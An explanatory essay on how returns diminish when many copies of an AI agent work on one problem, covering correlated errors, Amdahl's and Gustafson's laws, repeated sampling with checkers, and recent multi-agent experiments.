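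The value of 0.7 comes from an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66–70% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70%. The questions test common misconceptions, which may have made the copies' errors more alike than they would be on other tasks.

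Some of the similarity comes from training that makes each copy better. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a larger model before and after preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards the kinds of answer people prefer. Accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, and the correlation between errors rose from 0.47 to 0.75.

The formula applies to votes, forecasts and reviews, where many copies judge the same thing. A thousand copies can still translate a thousand different documents, but the same mistake may appear in all of them, and a copy that checks another's translation is likely to miss the same errors. This makes it less likely that a company could replace its human checkers with more copies of the agent that did the work.

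### Making copies differ

The easiest remedy is to give the copies different instructions. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five further days when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing the weight given to different training examples.

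Without those suggestions, the copies reached almost three times the human score but made much less progress than the directed team. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues sorted the copies' ideas into eleven families and found that the undirected team quickly concentrated on a few of them. Giving each copy a sentence or so of instruction was enough to prevent this.

Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic and subject expert, helped less on Begin and colleagues' betting questions. It lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, so ten copies were worth about 2.1 independent agents instead of about 1.6. Mixing two model families brought this to about 2.2. Also using small models, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that variety helped more on reasoning benchmarks, where two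 different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones.

Variety helps only if someone can tell which result is best. A well-known theorem by Hong and Page shows that a diverse group can outperform individually better agents. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes an effective way to combine what the members produce. In the Claude Opus 4.6 experiment, an automatic score identified the best results, but many research questions have no such score.

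Developers could also vary the weights. Trammell thinks present copies are much less diverse than a human team, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But neural networks are easier to change than brains, so he expects fine-tuning (further training on selected material) will eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Varying the weights would lose part of the advantage Shulman describes, because the developer would have to test each variant's motives separately.

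Developers could also train models for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will stop writing a role for each agent and instead train models to decide how many copies to start, how to divide the work and how to settle conflicts. An Anthropic experiment supports the first half of this prediction. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game, and it made little difference whether their instructions set out roles, appointed one agent as chief executive or just told them to work together.

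The choice of model mattered much more. The older models worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and many were abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared code and got most of its changes into the finished program. The games were bad in every case.

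## Which work can be split among copies

Building a computer game is hard to split among agents because the graphics, rules and controls have to fit together, so a change by one agent can break what another has just finished. Searching for security flaws was easier to split because an agent could examine one piece of code without waiting for the others. The benefit of adding copies therefore depends on the job as well as on how well the copies cooperate.

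### What makes a job easy to divide

Suppose a company wants to translate a large program from one programming language into another. Many copies can help if each can translate a file without knowing much about the rest of the program. But some steps are serial, meaning they cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. For example, someone has to decide how the files will exchange data, and a copy that starts translating before then may have to start again.

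The copies also have to tell one another about their changes. If any copy may need to talk to any other, 5 copies form 10 pairs and 100 copies form 4,950. A single coordinator needs only one channel to each copy, but the copies may then have to wait for the coordinator. At the end, someone has to merge the files and check whether the new program works. This is quick if the company has good automatic tests, but slow if a person has to read every line.

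A job suits many copies if it has separable parts and few steps that must be done in order, and if it takes little effort to communicate, combine the results and check them. Many jobs meet only some of these conditions. A hundred copies can write a hundred alternative first chapters of a novel without communicating, but an editor then has to read them all to find the best. If thirty copies each write one chapter of the same novel, the chapters probably won't fit together.

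### Amdahl's law

The classic argument about serial steps comes from Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM who doubted that linking many processors was the way to build faster computers. About 40% of the instructions that programs executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and this work seemed to be sequential. He thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Even with reductions in that range, and with all other instructions taking no time, a computer would run only five to seven times as fast.

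Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the formula that now bears his name is easy to derive. Suppose that one copy does a job in 1 unit of time, and that a share *p* of this time goes on work that many copies can do at once. This is the parallelisable share. With *N* copies, that part takes *p* ÷ *N*, while the serial part still takes 1 − *p*. So:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *N*)

If the translation takes one copy 100 hours, of which 5 are serial, *p* is 0.95. A hundred copies do the other 95 hours in 0.95 hours and finish the job in 5.95 hours, about 17 times as fast as one copy. A million copies would still need the 5 serial hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 20 times. In general, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

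| Copies | Speed-up at *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.95 | At *p* = 0.99 | Elasticity at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 6.9 times | 9.2 times | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.98 times | 17 times | 50 times | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | nearly 2 times | 19.6 times | 91 times | 0.02 |

The elasticity in the last column is the parallel part's share of the time the job still takes. Extra copies shorten that part, so the elasticity falls as copies are added, and no single returns exponent describes such a job.

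The formula also leaves out the overhead of working together. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but do only 1.8 times the work, because they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at the same time.

However, Amdahl's law limits how soon one job can finish, which is different from how much a company can get done. In the translation example, the average copy is busy for only about one of the six hours. An employer usually has to pay people while they wait, but a developer can stop a waiting copy and use its chips for another job. If there are enough other jobs, the serial steps waste little compute.

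### Gustafson's reply

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to contradict Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics simulations ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as they would have on one. Their serial shares were 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200.

Gustafson's explanation was that people with more processors rarely use them to run the same job sooner. They run a larger job in about the same time, for example by simulating a metal beam in finer detail. Let *s* be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. A single processor would take *s* + (1 − *s*) × *N* times as long to do the enlarged job, so:

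scaled speed-up = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *N*

With *s* at 5% and 100 copies, this gives about 95 times, compared with 17 from Amdahl's formula.

The two formulas are consistent. Amdahl's uses the serial share of the running time on a single processor, while Gustafson's uses the share on the parallel machine. On a single processor, the serial part of Sandia's enlarged jobs would have taken only four to eight millionths of the time, and with that share Amdahl's formula gives the same speed-ups as Gustafson's.

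Which formula applies depends on what an AI developer wants from a larger budget. If it wants a particular result sooner, such as repairing a failing training run, Amdahl's formula applies because the job is fixed. If it uses the extra copies to test a hundred variants of a training method in a week instead of one variant, Gustafson's formula fits better, although the later variants will probably be worth less than the first.

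Gustafson also assumed that the serial part stays the same size as the job grows. That was roughly true of his simulations, where the serial part was work like loading the program. It is less likely to be true of research if someone has to read every result before deciding what to try next.

### A test on teams of agents

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had to write 20 short Python functions, each in its own file and with its own tests. The functions formed a library of mathematical tools, a program for analysing sales data, or a program for drawing images. All the agents in a team were copies of the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

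The researchers varied how many of the functions formed a chain, in which each had to wait for the one before. The last column of the table is the speed-up that Amdahl's formula gives for five agents.

| Type of job | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | *p* | Amdahl's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 3.6 times |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 times |

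In the first experiment, a program divided the functions among the agents before they began. As the law predicts, teams gained most on the highly parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. Even on the highly parallel jobs, the typical speed-up across team sizes was 2.19 times, significantly below the bound. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below the bound. On the highly serial jobs, teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast.

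The bounds are slightly too strict for these jobs. Amdahl's formula assumes that no parallel work happens during the serial part, but here one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote the independent functions. If all the functions take equally long, two agents can finish a mixed job in half the time one agent would need, whereas the formula puts the minimum at three quarters. The agents therefore fell further short of what was possible than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

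In the second experiment, the agents had to divide the work themselves. The median speed-up fell from 1.36 times to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote each other's files and tried to write functions that depended on others not yet written. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. In one run, three agents claimed the first function, and one wrote it to round to three decimal places and another to two. Larger teams used more tokens without getting faster.

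Agents with nothing to do kept sending messages. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, including a promise to "stand by and cheer them on". One advantage of self-organised teams was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one. The slowest agent held up each round by a median of 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when the program assigned the work.

The results probably overstate how well self-organised teams performed, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that ran out of time and left out the ones that never finished. Only self-organised teams had such runs, and they needed 91 repeats. But all three models are now well behind the best, and Anthropic's game-building experiment suggests that newer models have fewer conflicts over files.

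In that experiment it made little difference whether the instructions set out roles, while here a fixed division of labour helped a lot, probably because the researchers had already split the job into 20 exact specifications and knew which depended on which. Nobody has such a list at the start of an open-ended project, so someone has to work it out first, which is a serial step. A test with five agents also doesn't show what happens in much larger teams or in research.

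### Many attempts at one problem

Copies can also help without dividing the job. Each attempts the whole problem, and the company keeps an attempt that succeeds. The copies don't need to communicate, and nobody has to combine their results.

If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, it fails with probability 1 − *q*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so:

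chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Returns are almost linear at first and then diminish, because an extra attempt adds nothing if another one succeeds.

The formula can greatly overestimate the share of problems solved when *q* varies between problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the other nine. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve only about 10% of them, rather than the 63% given by the formula. Across the whole set, attempts at the same problem are correlated, because a failed first attempt makes it more likely that the problem is one of the hard ones and that the next attempt will fail too. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More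 Sampling Hurts* that using the average success rate in the formula gives only an upper limit in such cases.

Repeated attempts can succeed much less often than a model's average success rate suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published results for Llama 3 8B, a small and old model, on 128 mathematics problems. The model's average success rate was 27% per attempt, which would imply 96% success after ten attempts if every problem were equally hard for it. It actually reached 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems. Switching to a different model, Gemma 7B, would have been of limited help, since it mostly got stuck on the same problems.

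More attempts keep helping, but slowly. Bay and Yearick show that if difficulty varies between problems in a certain smooth way, the share of problems left unsolved falls as a power of the number of attempts. If that power is one half, for example, a developer needs four times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share.

*UpSkill (2026)*, a paper on training models to give more varied answers, offers a rule of thumb for correlated attempts. The rule is the formula for pooled judgements, applied to attempts instead of agents. The paper describes it as crude. It is too pessimistic when there are many attempts, because it puts a fixed limit on their combined value, however many there are, whereas the chance of at least one success keeps rising until the model has solved every problem it can ever solve.

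Developers can reduce the waste by making the attempts differ. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens, and independent random numbers sometimes fall close together, which produces near-duplicate attempts. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) spreads the random numbers more evenly across a batch and reaches the same success rate with 25–47% fewer attempts.

Training can have the opposite effect. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary (2026)* examines training that rewards a model for answers that an automatic checker accepts, and warns that success on one attempt and success over many can move in opposite directions. For example, with one attempt per problem, a model that always solves the same half of the problems beats a model that has a 30% chance of solving each one. With 20 attempts per problem, the first model still solves half and the second solves nearly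 all of them. A developer might therefore want a different model for running many copies than for running one.

### Finding the attempt that worked

A correct answer among a hundred is of little use if nobody can tell which one it is. Suppose that a checker accepts a right answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and that the company picks at random from the answers that the checker accepts. A given attempt is right and accepted with probability *qt*, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *q*)*f*. However many attempts the company makes, Iyengar shows that its chance of ending up with a right answer cannot exceed:

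*qt* ÷ (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If 1% of attempts at a problem are right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Extra attempts don't change that proportion, so the chance that an accepted answer is right stays at about 50%. It would be 17% if the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers, and 91% if it accepted 0.1%. Harder problems, where fewer attempts are right, therefore need a more accurate checker.

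Without a checker, a company could take the most common answer, but this only works if that answer is right. If it is wrong, more attempts make majority voting more likely to choose it. Given enough attempts, Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the mathematics problems, but the accuracy of majority voting levelled off near 43%.

A trained checker can stall in the same way. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry (2026)*, doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60% to 69%, but the share for which the checker chose a right answer stayed at 38%.

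Shared mistakes also limit how much extra AI judges can help. On one mathematics benchmark, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. When judges share mistakes like this, a majority vote can make the final choice less accurate, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

Long jobs need checks on partial work as well as on the finished result. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models (2026)* points out that a checker of finished work may not help choose between half-finished attempts. For example, a test suite that can reject a broken program can't identify which of ten early designs would have led to a working one.

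Repeated attempts therefore suit problems where a machine can check the answer quickly and almost perfectly. The best case is mathematical proofs written in a language that a computer can verify. Software tests are less reliable, since an incorrect program can pass a limited set of them. Research plans and business strategies usually have no quick check.

### More copies or faster ones

A developer might instead use the same compute to run fewer but faster copies, or to train a better model. Yudkowsky ranked the options in 2013 as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". He used "size" to mean a larger mind of the same design and "quality" to mean a better design.

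He argued for speed over quantity because a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones, but the reverse is not always true. A processor that is ten times as fast can run ten jobs in turn and finish them as soon as ten ordinary processors would. But if a job has ten steps that must be done in order, ten ordinary processors are no quicker than one. In Amdahl's terms, extra speed shortens the serial steps too. If 95% of a job can be parallelised, making one copy 100 times as fast gives a 100-fold speed-up, compared with 17-fold from 100 copies.

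The ranking ignores price, though, and a developer may not be able to buy much speed. As Yudkowsky noted, chip makers had hardly raised the speed of sequential calculation since 2004 and had mostly made chips do more calculations at once.

Yudkowsky also used evidence from human groups. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The crowd played far better than its best member could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky added in a note that this is much weaker evidence than it seems, because Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions. He also thought that science had sped up far less than the growing number of scientists would suggest, and he mostly blamed human institutions. Unlike members of the crowd, AI systems could copy chess skill from one another, so some of his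 evidence about the limits of adding more people may not apply to copies of an AI system.

Hanson's growth model accounted only for growth in the number of machine workers, which he called an "intelligence population explosion." He justified this by saying that economists know a lot about what human workers produce and almost nothing about minds of a new design. When Yudkowsky objected that the model ignored speed and quality, Hanson replied that he didn't necessarily think a factor was negligible because he left it out, and that every model has to omit something important. Yudkowsky agreed in general but thought this omission made the estimates predictably too low.

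The disagreement is partly about the kind of work being done. An economy contains millions of separate jobs, from translating contracts to answering customers' questions, so counting workers is a reasonable start. Research on the next AI model is more like one large job in which later discoveries build on earlier ones, so Yudkowsky's argument is stronger there.

### Slow and fast companies

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* combines number, speed and skill in a thought experiment about three AI companies with the same total compute.

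| Company | Workers | Skill | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | none above today's median | one week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | today's mixture | one year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | all close to today's best | 50 years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its own time or less. If so, by this argument, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is about 20 times.

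The workforce sizes take diminishing returns into account. SlowCorp has 800 workers, NormalCorp has 4,000 and AutomatedCorp has 200,000, so the first step up is fivefold and the second is fiftyfold. Both steps multiply output by a little over 3 if the returns exponent is 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, since 5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2.

The estimate depends much more on the workers' speed than on their number, which weakens the objection that large projects are hard to manage and that copied research groups may keep making the same discoveries. Even at a harsh exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to making the original workforce about five times as fast (50^0.4 is 4.8). Thinking 50 times as fast counts in full, so together they amount to 240 times the labour, before any gain in skill. If the extra workers added nothing, the 50-fold gain from speed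 would remain. The guess of 20 is much lower because the company has no more compute for experiments than before.

The comparison has weaknesses that Greenblatt and Lifland partly acknowledge. People need time to get started on a project, so cutting a year to a week may hurt progress more than stretching it to 50 years would help. SlowCorp might also fail because today's research methods suit companies with far more labour per unit of compute, a problem that has no counterpart at AutomatedCorp. A field that had always worked at SlowCorp's pace would have developed other methods. Greenblatt replies to such doubts that researchers 50 times slower than us could make the same argument that their own pace was nearly fast enough, and they would be wrong. This is a good reason not to assume that the returns to faster labour run out exactly at human speed, but it does not establish the figure of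 20.

### Skill as a number of copies

Growth models are simpler if they can count a more skilled researcher as several ordinary ones. One way to do this starts from differences in skill among people. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation more skilled makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and that tripling the number of researchers would do the same. One standard deviation of skill then counts as three times as many copies. If both ratios hold for each further standard deviation, an increase of six makes progress about 11 times as fast and counts as 729 times as many copies.

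The method assumes that greater skill is equivalent to extra copies and that extra copies keep helping without limit. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but the hope is that their errors roughly cancel, so using the method doesn't require believing that 729 times as many ordinary researchers would work 11 times as fast. This could work if each step of skill keeps adding the same percentage.

The objection is that some discoveries may be beyond any number of less skilled researchers. A researcher who had read and understood everything on the internet might easily find many ideas that no existing group could find at all. Past data on how quickly ideas get harder to find would then be a poor guide, because they come from people with much the same knowledge. METR's comparison with apple-picking supports the objection, since a second run of the same agent found little that the first had missed.

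The formula for repeated attempts suggests that extra copies should be able to substitute for skill when each copy has some chance of success. If more skill raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 10%, about ten copies without that skill would do as well, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. If it raises the chance from zero to 10%, no number of copies would be enough.

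A model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt may seldom be exactly zero. With repeated attempts, Llama 3 8B produced a right answer to nearly all of its mathematics problems, including those it rarely got right, although some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. But a company has to pay for every attempt, so a chance of one in a billion is not much more useful to it than zero.

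## What experiments find when more agents are added

Experiments that add agents usually also add compute, which makes the effects of the two easy to confuse. If four agents each get as much compute as a single agent had, a better result may only show that more compute helps. If the four share the single agent's compute, the experiment tests whether dividing the work is better than concentrating it, but not what a developer would gain from using more compute. Researchers have made both kinds of comparison, though few have tried more than two or three team sizes.

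### Dividing a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison. The researchers gave nine models the same tools, instructions and maximum number of steps, and varied whether one agent or a team did the task. In some teams the agents worked separately until a program joined their answers. In others they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. An early version of the paper, which Kim and Liu summarise in a 2026 post of the same name, covered 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The current version covers 260, on six benchmarks.

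Teams had their largest advantage over a single agent in financial analysis. A single agent succeeded on 35% of the tasks on average and a team with a coordinator on 63%, a relative improvement of 81%. The single agent went through sources one at a time and covered too little material, while the team could look into several subjects at once.

Teams did worst relative to a single agent on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where the success rate fell from 57% for one agent to between 17% and 35% for the teams. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although the lookup was instant, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. On the other four benchmarks, which cover web browsing, office work, software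 repair and command-line tasks, the best kind of team did between 2% worse and 9% better than a single agent.

The pattern agrees with Mieczkowski and colleagues' coding test, in which teams gained least on jobs with a long chain of steps. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to worsen performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time, since there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. If this is right, better models will make teams less useful on any given task. But the finding rests on only six benchmarks, and the Minecraft task had both a high single-agent score and steps that depended on one another, so it is hard to tell which of the two made teams do worse. Kim and colleagues' fitted formula explains 37% of the variation in performance, down from 51% in the earlier version, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement in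 87% of new cases.

Kim and Liu write that agents working separately amplify errors by a factor of 17, compared with about 4 under a coordinator. The current paper defines this figure as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. When Kim and colleagues compare the share of failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

### More tokens or better teamwork

Earlier comparisons often let the team of agents use more compute than the single agent. In 2025 Anthropic released a research tool in which a lead agent sends other agents to search the web. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the team did 90% better than a single agent on an internal test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, for example, the team divided up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched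 slowly, one at a time, and failed.

The same engineers found that, on a benchmark of hard web searches, token use explained 80% of the differences in agents' performance. They concluded that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". In their data, an ordinary agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team typically used almost four times as many tokens as one agent.

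The team may still have been the best way to use those tokens. Each agent's context could hold only about 200,000 tokens, so a single agent could not just read four times as much. But to measure the value of teamwork, Anthropic would have had to compare the team with a single agent that used the same number of tokens in another way, such as by making several separate attempts.

Token counts can also make a large team look more efficient than it is. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) reports on teams of 1 to 32 agents that built eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight agents and then rose, and Wu and colleagues call eight the most efficient size.

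But a larger team was building the same application, and total token use kept rising as agents joined. Suppose, hypothetically, that one agent uses 1 million tokens and eight agents use 4 million. Tokens per agent have halved, but the application takes four times as many tokens. Tokens per agent were lowest at eight agents, and beyond that size total token use grew faster than the team. This suggests rising coordination overhead, but the scaling test did not measure how fast the teams worked or how good their applications were, so it doesn't establish whether eight agents were worth paying for.

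### Why longer runs and larger teams stall

AI research often consists of improving a number, such as the speed of a program or the prediction error of a small model. An agent can propose a change, measure the result and try again until the budget runs out.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four parallel agents on four tasks of this kind, with the same total budget of $20 or $40 per run. All the agents used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On average over three runs, the four agents scored 21% and 10% higher than the single agent on two programming puzzles, and their program for a simulated chip needed 14% fewer cycles. They did no better than the single agent at improving the training of a small language model.

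Much of this gain came from making a bad result less likely. On the first puzzle, the single agent's results varied widely, which lowered its average, but its best run came within 5% of the four agents' best.

Both arrangements then stalled. The four agents improved their average result on the first puzzle by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Letting agents see one another's programs did not prevent the stall.

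Tan and colleagues blame the history that each agent accumulates. As a session on the first puzzle grew longer, a typical edit shrank from around 100 lines to a few. On the chip task, single agents produced nothing new in 532 of 763 turns, and those turns used two thirds of the money. In almost all of them, the agent just declared that it could get no further. One agent called 1,710 cycles "the practical limit" but later reached 1,644, and a team eventually reached 1,077.

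The remedy was to delete everything except the best program found so far and let fresh agents start from it. Tan and colleagues took a team that had stalled on the first puzzle and gave each agent 30 more attempts. The team's best result improved by 1.4% when the agents kept their history and by 9.2% when they started fresh. The fresh agents also cost less because they had less to reread. With three such resets, a team of four that could see one another's programs beat the four separate agents on every task, by 10% on average. Shulman's proposal to keep restarting emulations from a saved copy had a similar purpose, although he was more worried about tiredness and loyalty.

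Some of the diminishing returns in long runs therefore come from how developers manage the agents, which developers can fix. Returns still diminished with resets, since the first reset raised the average score on the first puzzle by 11% and the third by only 1.7%. Resets also helped a single agent, which improved its result by 4.5% for $3.44, while the team improved its result by 9.2% for $15.32. The team got about twice the improvement for more than four times the money, which corresponds to a returns exponent of about 0.5. This figure is very rough, because there were only three runs of each and they started from different programs.

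### From two agents to fourteen

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent at an equal number of experiments rather than equal spending. The standard team has nine copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three propose experiments, six run them, and all nine discuss proposals on a forum. The baseline was Autoresearch, a single-agent program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The team used more tokens than the single agent.

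On the task of training a small language model, the team took 34 experiments to reach an error that the single agent reached in 65. But after 50 experiments their errors were close, at 0.9777 for the team and 0.9790 for the single agent (lower is better). When Gao and colleagues repeated the team's run, it ended at 0.9795 and 0.9780, so the single agent's result lies within the team's range. The single agent continued past 50 experiments and matched the team's error after 83.

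The team did better in a second test, which started from a program it had already improved. It found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The most convincing result comes from a biology task, predicting how mutations change the binding of the coronavirus's spike protein. Both the team and the single agent started from a strong existing method. Over three runs, the team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measurements, compared with 0.809 for the single agent, and every team run beat every single-agent run.

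Gao and colleagues also varied team size, which few others have done. In the table, the protein task starts from scratch instead of from the existing method, and the drug task is to predict which compounds block a channel in heart cells.

| Task | One agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety (higher is better) | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
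| Protein binding (higher is better) | 0.593 | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Language model (lower is better) | 0.9790 | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The team of 14 was never the best, and on the protein task every increase beyond two agents made the result worse. Two more runs with nine agents gave 0.635 and 0.685 on that task, so ordinary variation between runs probably does not explain the fall from 0.874. On the drug task, such variation could explain the difference between 9 and 14 agents, because repeated runs with nine ranged from 0.830 to 0.867.

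These figures are for adding agents that compete for a limited number of experiments. A developer that also bought more GPUs could expect better returns, at least in speed. When the same team had four GPUs instead of one, each experiment took 4.4 minutes on average instead of 9.7. The speed-up was only about twofold because the agents spent as long thinking as before. By Amdahl's formula, about 70% of the job could be done in parallel, so more GPUs alone could never make it more than three or four times as fast.

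### Sharing, roles and the choice of model

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a leader that assigns different roles to the team's researcher agents and decides which findings to pass on. The paper compares this team with OpenAI's Codex working alone towards a set goal, using GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra. The team did better on all six measures with both models. However, on most of the tasks, each researcher agent had as much time as the lone agent (one hour for speeding up a GPU program and two hours for AI research). The team therefore had much more labour, so the comparison cannot show that it was more efficient.

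Switching from Luna to the better model, Astra, increased the speed-up far more than adding agents did, as Yudkowsky's ranking of quality above quantity would suggest. On seven GPU programs, the average speed-up with Luna was 1.7 times for one agent and 2.3 times for a team. With Astra, it was 6.3 times for one agent and 8.6 times for a team.

The same study included a fairer test, which compared different groups of four agents working on GPU programs. Agents that shared findings produced a faster program than agents working separately in five of seven cases and a slower one in two, once by 31%. Agents that shared findings and also had different roles produced the fastest program in all seven cases. Some margins were only 1–2%, and each test was run only once, so a few of these wins may be luck.

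Different roles may work for the same reason as the starting suggestions did in Anthropic's experiment of April 2026. In that experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two people recovered 23%. This comparison was also uneven, because the people worked for seven days while the copies had five days each, or up to 45 days of agent labour in total. Because it compares the copies with people, it doesn't show how much the ninth copy added.

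### Eight robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 1, 4 and 8 robots, each with its own coding agent. The agents wrote control programs, tried them on the robots and copied ideas that had worked for other agents. One robot took about five hours to learn to push a T-shaped block into place, and eight took about two. The time to learn a second task, inserting pins into holes, fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

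Eight times as many robots therefore learned a little over twice as fast, which gives an exponent of about 0.4. Total robot time for the first task rose from 5 hours to 16. Each robot also stood idle more of the time because its agent was reading about the others' work. On the pin task, token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then much faster between four and eight.

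Xiao and colleagues measured the time to reach a fixed target, where some diminishing returns are normal. A company that badly wanted a working robot by the evening might accept using 16 robot-hours instead of 5. One with eight different tasks to teach would do better to give each robot its own task.

### Four copies with the same idea

*Athanor* (2026), by Zhou, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and several universities, is the most ambitious of these studies. It gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and the task of turning a raw language model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. After 104 hours, the agents had raised the model's average score on six tests from 16 to 67, about level with the instruction-following version released by the model's maker. The two versions were again level on a second set of tests that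 the agents did not know about. The project cost about $11,800, of which the agents' tokens made up only 9%.

Sharing probably helped. For the first 16 hours the agents read some of one another's files but exchanged no models. They began exchanging models within a minute of learning that the final result would count for the team. Among the models that led to the final one, the best trained by a single agent scored 61.7, and averaging several agents' models raised the score to 65.5.

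But the four copies had nearly the same ideas. Within an hour, each had chosen the same public dataset as its main source, and that dataset made up 76–87% of the public data in their first training mixtures. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets. The agents later tried other data twice, but scores were lower and they dropped each attempt after one round of experiments. Progress slowed sharply, with the team spending $2,400 to reach a score of about 60 and about $8,000 to gain the last six points.

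Zhou and colleagues conclude that, once the agents could run experiments easily, the clearest limit was how many different ideas they tried. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the copies different suggestions or by mixing models. Higher scores were certainly possible, since the maker's best reasoning version of the same model scores 80.5 on the same tests. The study had no run with one agent, or with four that could not share with each other, so it is unclear how much of the result depended on having a team.

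The table compares these studies. The budget column matters most when reading the results.

| Study | Task | Agents | Budget | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Six benchmarks | Four kinds of team | Same maximum number of steps | One agent | From 81% better to 70% worse |
| Anthropic, 2025 research tool | Web research | A lead agent and helpers | Typically almost 4 times the tokens | One agent | 90% better |
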